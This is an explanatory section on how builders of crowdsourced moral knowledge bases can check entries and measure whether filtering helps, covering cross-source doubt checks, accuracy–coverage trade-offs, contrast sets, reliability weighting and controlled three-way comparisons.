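A softer check looks for conflicts between entries and sources outside the crowd. In 2014, Rzepka and Araki proposed comparing what their program learned from Japanese blogs with highly cited research papers, to guard against mass delusions such as conspiracy theories. In 2015, they called this a "doubt mechanism" and proposed adding legal documents and blogs in other languages. They described it as future work in both papers.

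The program judged preventing a war to be bad because it had found few examples, and one of them contained the words "misery" and "tragedy". Checking that judgment against almost any outside source would have exposed the error.

Each source helps find different mistakes. Research papers can correct a factual belief behind a moral judgement, such as that a treatment is harmless, but they seldom settle the judgement itself. Laws cover many serious wrongs but little rudeness, and a legal act can still be cruel. Blogs in other languages can reveal a local prejudice or a campaign that has reached only one country. They would also conflict with accurate entries about local customs, so a conflict over table manners is much weaker evidence of a mistake than one over violence.

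Because all these sources are fallible, a person should review any entry that triggers a conflict before it is deleted. Rzepka and Araki don't mention human reviewers, but an example shows why they are needed. Suppose 100 of 100,000 entries are seriously wrong, and a check catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags 90 bad entries and 999 sound ones. Automatic deletion would remove about eleven sound entries for every bad one, and many of the sound ones would probably be unusual customs or minority views. Reviewers would have to read 1,089 entries, which is manageable for a collection of that size.

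A builder can use the same procedure with axioms. An axiom can block an entry automatically when the link is short and obvious, as it is between stabbing someone and harm. When the link is long or depends on a disputed fact, as it was between talking back to a teacher and harm, the system can show a reviewer each step and let them decide whether it holds.

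## Measuring whether quality control made the knowledge more useful

Every check on a knowledge base takes time or money, and most remove some sound contributions along with the bad. A builder has to measure how well the knowledge base works afterwards to find out whether a check was worth it.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How a builder can be misled |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new cases | Right verdicts ÷ verdicts given | Removing hard cases from the test raises it |
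| Coverage | Cases with a verdict ÷ cases asked about | Keeping careless entries raises it |
| Rate of serious errors | Opposite or dangerous verdicts ÷ cases asked about | Answering "unclear" to everything lowers it to zero |
| Performance in a later application | Results of the application with each version of the data | Other parts of the application may explain the change |

Filtering can improve one measure and harm another. Suppose a system must judge 100 acts. With unfiltered data, it gives a verdict on 80 and gets 48 right. Filtering leaves too little data about some acts, so the system gives a verdict on only 50 and gets 35 right. Accuracy rises from 60% to 70% and wrong verdicts fall from 32 to 15, but coverage drops from 80% to 50%.

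Researchers often combine accuracy and coverage in an F-score. Precision is the share of verdicts given that are right, and recall is the share of all cases that get a right verdict:

F = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the example, F falls from 0.53 to 0.47, so someone who looked only at F would reject the filter, even though accuracy alone would favor adopting it.

### Filtering blog sentences

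Rzepka and Araki faced this trade-off in 2015, when they revised their program for judging acts by what happens afterwards in Japanese blogs. The program puts the verb into 15 conditional forms, such as "if" forms in the present and past, and retrieves up to 100 blog passages for each. The new version then applied several filters:

- It skipped sentences that were very short, very long or contained explanations in brackets.
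- It counted a good or bad consequence only if the word came after the act. A man who was unhappy until he married is not evidence against marriage.
- It ignored consequence words that the sentence negated.
- It counted identical sentences from the same blog only once.

To test the program, seven students rated 68 acts from −5 to +5. Acts with an average rating above 2.5 counted as good, those below −2.5 as bad, and the rest as ambiguous. The program scored one point if its verdict matched the students', half a point if only one of the two verdicts was ambiguous, and zero if the verdicts were opposite.

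The F-score fell slightly, from 0.467 to 0.445, while the number of opposite verdicts fell from six to two. The filters probably lowered recall, since they left fewer sentences to count. Rzepka and Araki say low recall is one of the program's biggest drawbacks. For "killing a president", for example, none of the sentences the program found contained a word from its lists.

For a program that might guide a robot, four fewer opposite verdicts could easily be worth a small loss in F-score. But the evidence of an improvement is weak. The new version corrected all six of the old opposite verdicts and introduced two others. If its changes were as likely to create such an error as to remove one, a split at least this uneven would occur about 29% of the time. Rzepka and Araki also switched search engines and edited the word lists, so the filters may not have caused the reduction.

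One of the new errors was the mistaken verdict on preventing a war. The other concerned "preventing conception", where most of the bloggers who described the consequences were writing about how their pets had reacted. These bloggers were presumably sincere and accurate, so testing their honesty or attention would not have helped. The program needed to identify who was undergoing the procedure, and Rzepka and Araki propose adding this kind of analysis.

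The researchers also varied how one-sided the evidence had to be before the program called an act good or bad. Requiring more one-sided evidence reduced the number of opposite verdicts, because the program called more acts ambiguous. Builders should therefore always report serious errors such as these together with coverage, the share of acts the program calls good or bad.

### Filtering permissions for a maths game

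In some applications, a wrong "yes" is much worse than a wrong "no". In *Using the Crowd to Prevent Harmful AI Behavior*, Mandel, Best and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers to decide which hints an AI system could safely show to children in a maths game. A misleading hint could teach a child something false, while withholding a good one does less harm. The researchers therefore cared most about precision, the share of "yes" answers that were correct.

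All workers had to pass a question with a known answer of "yes". Some also saw a "fake gold" question, which contained a hint addressed to the worker and therefore obviously wrong for any student. The researchers excluded anyone who approved it. In later rounds, some workers had to explain each "yes" answer, or every answer, before continuing. One researcher judged the accepted answers without knowing which version of the task had produced them.

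| Round and task design | "Yes" answers kept | Precision | Correct, approximately | Wrong, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: ordinary check | 37 | 27% | 10 | 27 |
| 1: fake gold | 9 | 61% | 5 or 6 | 3 or 4 |
| 2: fake gold | 23 | 30% | 7 | 16 |
| 2: fake gold, explain "yes" | 15 | 87% | 13 | 2 |
| 3: fake gold, explain "yes" | 11 | 73% | 8 | 3 |
| 3: fake gold, explain every answer | 37 | 45% | 17 | 20 |

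In the first round, fake gold more than doubled precision but left about half as many correct permissions. The gain in precision was based on only nine answers. With the same design, precision fell to 30% in the second round and was 24% in a fourth. Those rounds had no group without fake gold, so worse workers could explain the drop, but both figures are close to the 27% that the ordinary check achieved.

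Asking workers to explain their "yes" answers has better support, since precision was above 70% in two rounds. It makes "no" the easier answer, which suits a task where a wrong "yes" does the most harm. In the third round, 10.3% of answers were "yes" under this design, compared with 32.5% when workers had to explain every answer. The two designs did not differ in precision by a statistically significant amount.

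If the third round's counts are accurate, the better design depends on how much harm a wrong hint does relative to the good a correct one does. If a wrong hint does *k* times as much harm as a correct one does good, explaining only "yes" answers has a net benefit of 8 − 3*k*, and explaining every answer has a net benefit of 17 − 20*k*. Explaining only "yes" answers, the stricter design, is therefore better when *k* is above about 0.53. A builder who thinks a misleading hint does at least as much harm as a useful one does good should choose it despite the loss of coverage.

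The same asymmetry would bias a moral knowledge base meant to describe public opinion. If contributors had to explain only their "acceptable" answers, some would choose "wrong" to save time, and the entries would make the public look stricter than it is.

In the fourth round, Mandel and colleagues let some workers write general rules about where a hint could appear instead of judging one situation at a time. For the same cost of about $109, the rules produced 1,246 permissions with an estimated precision of 41%, while individual judgments produced 269 at 24%. Coverage and precision both improved, but the number of wrong permissions rose from roughly 200 to 735. Builders should therefore report the number of serious errors as well as the rate, especially when a new method creates many more entries.

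### High scores on familiar items

Researchers usually test a model on held-out items, which come from the same collection as the training data but were not used in training. In a revised version of *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang and colleagues reported that Delphi gave the right verdict on 92.8% of held-out items from Commonsense Norm Bank, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. Those models are now mainly of historical interest, but many projects still test their data this way.

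A score like Delphi's shows that a model has learned to predict the crowd's judgments, but not that those judgments are right, because the same kind of contributors supplied both the training items and the test answers. If they shared a prejudice, the model would score higher for repeating it.

Held-out items can also be too similar to the training items. Norm Bank has about five examples for every rule in Social Chemistry. If a builder divides such examples at random between training and testing, the model may recognise a test item as a reworded version of a rule it saw in training. All versions of a rule, and preferably all rules by the same contributor, should therefore be kept together in either the training set or the test set.

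Another result suggests that the test is a poor measure of the quality of individual entries. Delphi scored 86.9% when trained on only 0.1% of the examples, fewer than 2,000. That is about six points below the 93.2% that Jiang and colleagues report for the full training data. A filter that removed everything about an uncommon custom would therefore hardly change the score.

Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 new situations by adding details to simple acts, such as ignoring a phone call during a meeting. Delphi's accuracy on these was 16.1% higher than GPT-3's. When a detail changed people's judgement, Delphi's judgement always changed in the same direction, but it matched the size of the change only 74.5% of the time. These situations are a better test than held-out items because the researchers chose cases where the details matter.

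### Changing a few words

A contrast set is a group of small variations on a test item, usually chosen so that some of them change the right answer. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) counts a model as consistent on a set only if it gets every variation right. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each of four variations right, independently, it will be consistent on only about 66% of sets.

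In *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, Fitzgerald (2024) made contrast sets for Moral Stories, a dataset whose creators had trained a classifier that was 99.8% accurate. Fitzgerald tested a close copy of that classifier on stories edited in several ways.

| Edit | Stories | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 99.6% |
| Names or genders changed | 324 | 100% |
| A different norm attached | 333 | 98.2% |
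| Wording that states the wrong verdict | 227 | 77.1% |
| Wording that hints at the wrong verdict | 101 | 59.4% |
| Facts changed so that the right verdict changes | 188 | 51.6% |

In one story, a child gave her classmates cigarettes, which Fitzgerald changed to candy cigarettes. The norm against pressuring people to smoke no longer applied, but the classifier's answer stayed the same. A classifier whose answers never changed after such edits would score close to zero, so an accuracy of 51.6% means that this one responded correctly to about half of them. When only an object in the story changed, it got 6 of 23 right.

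The way workers wrote the stories may explain part of the failure. *Moral Stories* (2020) describes stories that each contain a moral action and an immoral action, along with the likely consequence of each. Giving a classifier the norm, background and consequences as well as the action raised its accuracy from 84% to 99%. The classifier may have learned to associate happy endings with moral actions, which works on new stories from the same workers but not on edited ones. A filter for careless work wouldn't remove this pattern, because the workers were following the instructions.

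The contrast sets also have limits. One person made all the edits except the changes to names and genders, which ChatGPT made, and some of the groups are very small. A builder should have several people judge each edited case before using it to test a model.

A good contrast set also needs changes that should not affect the verdict, because a model that changed its verdict after every edit would still do well on Fitzgerald's factual changes. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added irrelevant text to Norm Bank scenarios. Every negative addition made language models more likely to answer "It's wrong", by up to 44%, and nine of the ten positive additions made them less likely to, by up to 25%.

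### When unsteady contributors leave the test

Accuracy also depends on whose answers the model has to predict. *Moral Change or Noise?*, the study of repeated kidney choices, compared people whose answers and decision rules were both steady with people whose answers and rules were both unsteady. Prediction error was 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the unsteady group, depending on the model. The gap was smallest for a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, which made more errors overall, and largest for small networks trained separately on each person's answers.

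For most training sessions, the networks also became less accurate about the unsteady group over time. A test soon after training would therefore overstate how useful the data would be weeks later.

Removing unsteady people can raise measured accuracy without improving the model's predictions. Suppose a model gets 10% of steady people's answers wrong and 26% of unsteady people's, and the two groups are the same size. Its overall error is 18%. If the builder removes the unsteady group from both the training data and the test, the error falls to 10%, even if the model's error rate for each person stays the same. Models trained on different versions of the data therefore need to be tested on the same people, including those the filter would remove.

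### Recent comparisons of filtered and unfiltered data

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have tested several alternatives to using every answer equally. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, trained language models on comparisons between two responses. They estimated each annotator's reliability with a form of Dawid and Skene's method, then gave less weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators disagreed:

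consistency = 1 + P × log₂P + (1 − P) × log₂(1 − P)

weight = ½ × (1 + tanh(consistency ÷ λ))

Here *P* is the reliability-weighted share of annotators who prefer one response, and λ controls how much the weights differ. A unanimous vote has a consistency of 1, while a three-to-two vote among equally reliable annotators has one of about 0.03. The weight can't fall below one half, so even an evenly divided comparison keeps at least half the influence of a unanimous one.

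Models trained this way did better on alignment benchmarks than models trained by standard methods. This supports using weights, at least for chatbot responses, but an overall benchmark score doesn't show whether the models now serve dissenters worse. The method still filters some of the data, because it removes comparisons that it classifies as ties. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes removal as most suitable when the problem is confined to identifiable annotators or items, because removal may otherwise discard valid answers too.

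*Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) instead kept the disagreement between annotators, by adding a layer to a language model to represent how each annotator labels the moral content of texts. The model became better at predicting individual annotators' labels but was weak at producing one combined label. It also needs the annotator's identity as input, which many applications can't provide. Whether keeping the disagreement helped therefore depends on the application.

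Rechecking answers can make little difference. For *MM-SCALE* (2026), people rated the moral acceptability of actions in scenarios with images. If a model's rating differed from theirs by at least one point, they had to confirm or change their answer. This happened in 5,284 of 21,977 scenarios, but people changed only 366 ratings, or 1.7% of the total. Leaving out the rechecked examples changed the overall ranking score, which runs from 0 to 1, by less than 0.01. The original ratings may have been sound, or people may have confirmed them without much thought.

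A builder should also check the labels that a filter changes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) tested filters that keep a preference label when it matches a scoring model's output and reverse it when it doesn't. With one older scoring model, people agreed with 69% of the kept labels but only 57% of the reversed ones, which is little better than the 50% expected by chance. That filter would be a poor basis for reversing someone's moral judgement. The project's own two-stage filter did better.

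Some filters work less well for particular groups. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) used language models to check whether subjective labels were reasonable. On a dataset about reclaimed slurs, the method did noticeably worse on the in-group data than on the out-group data, a difference that an average over both would have hidden.

Changing who supplies the data can also change the model. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on different groups' preferences behaved differently. If a speed check removed more women than men, the next model could become more tolerant of toxic language, and the builder might wrongly attribute the change to cleaner data.

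### A three-way test

Filtering changes both the quality and the amount of data, so comparing a filtered collection with the original confuses the two effects. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), which describes a model for evaluating other models' answers, avoided this by comparing filtered data with random samples of the same size, for example 20,000 items each. Filtering helped a lot on some datasets and less on others, so the developers used it only on some of them.

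A builder of a moral knowledge base can make both comparisons at once by training the same model three times: on all the data, on the filtered data, and on the data with the same number of contributions removed at random. If the filter removes whole contributors, the random removal should too. The builder should repeat the random removal several times, since one draw could be unusually lucky.

The hypothetical results below are for a population in which group A makes up 80% and group B 20%.

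| Training data | Accuracy for group A | Accuracy for group B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| Filtered | 88% | 58% | 82% |
| Same number removed at random | 81% | 61% | 77% |

Removing the same amount of data at random would lower overall accuracy by three points, but the filter raises it by two, so choosing which answers to remove adds five points. A builder who looked only at overall accuracy would keep the filter. But it lowers group B's accuracy from 64% to 58%, while random removal would lower it only to 61%, so the filter has probably removed sincere answers from group B.

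The test cases must come from outside the original collection. New people should write them, preferably on a different platform, and a fresh sample of the relevant population should judge them. If the entries are supposed to be defensible, reviewers should instead judge the cases by stated principles. Test contributors still need attention checks, but the builder must not clean their answers with the filter under test. Otherwise, a filter that removes dissenters would remove them from the test too, and so appear to have improved accuracy.

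Small groups need more test cases than their share of the population would give them. Suppose two models are tested on the same cases, and on a tenth of them one model is right and the other is wrong. With 1,000 cases, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, so a two-point gain is barely distinguishable from chance. With only 200 cases from group B, the standard error for that group is about 2.2 points. Testing each group on 1,000 cases and then weighting the results by population share would avoid this larger error.

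The builder can then put all three models into the application that will use them. Jiang and colleagues gave Delphi 100 examples of hate speech from each of two datasets, and it detected hate speech 4.05% and 5.81% better than the best alternative. They also used it to choose sentences for stories, which human judges rated as more caring, fair and loyal than other models' stories. The alternatives for hate speech included the model they had built Delphi on, so Norm Bank probably caused the improvement there. But they didn't compare filtered and unfiltered versions of Norm Bank, so the results don't show whether better quality control would have helped further.

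### Errors in the test answers

Even independent test answers contain mistakes, which make improvements look smaller. If 10% of the answers to yes-or-no questions are wrong at random, a model gets credit when it is right and the test answer is right, or when both are wrong:

measured accuracy = 0.9 × true accuracy + 0.1 × (1 − true accuracy)

A model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 82%, one with 95% scores 86%, and a perfect model would score 90%. The 95% model makes half as many errors as the 90% model, but its measured error rate is only four percentage points lower, at 14% instead of 18%.

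If three people judge each case independently and each is right 90% of the time, their majority answer is right 97.2% of the time. The two models would then score about 88% and 92%. Scoring against the majority answer works for cases with one right answer. Where the public is divided, the builder should compare the model's predicted share of people choosing each answer with the actual share.

Errors that the test shares with the training data can instead lead the builder to choose the worse model. Suppose a prejudice makes the crowd wrong about the same 10% of cases in both. A model that copies the crowd perfectly would score 100% despite a true accuracy of 90%, while a model that gets every case right would score only 90%.
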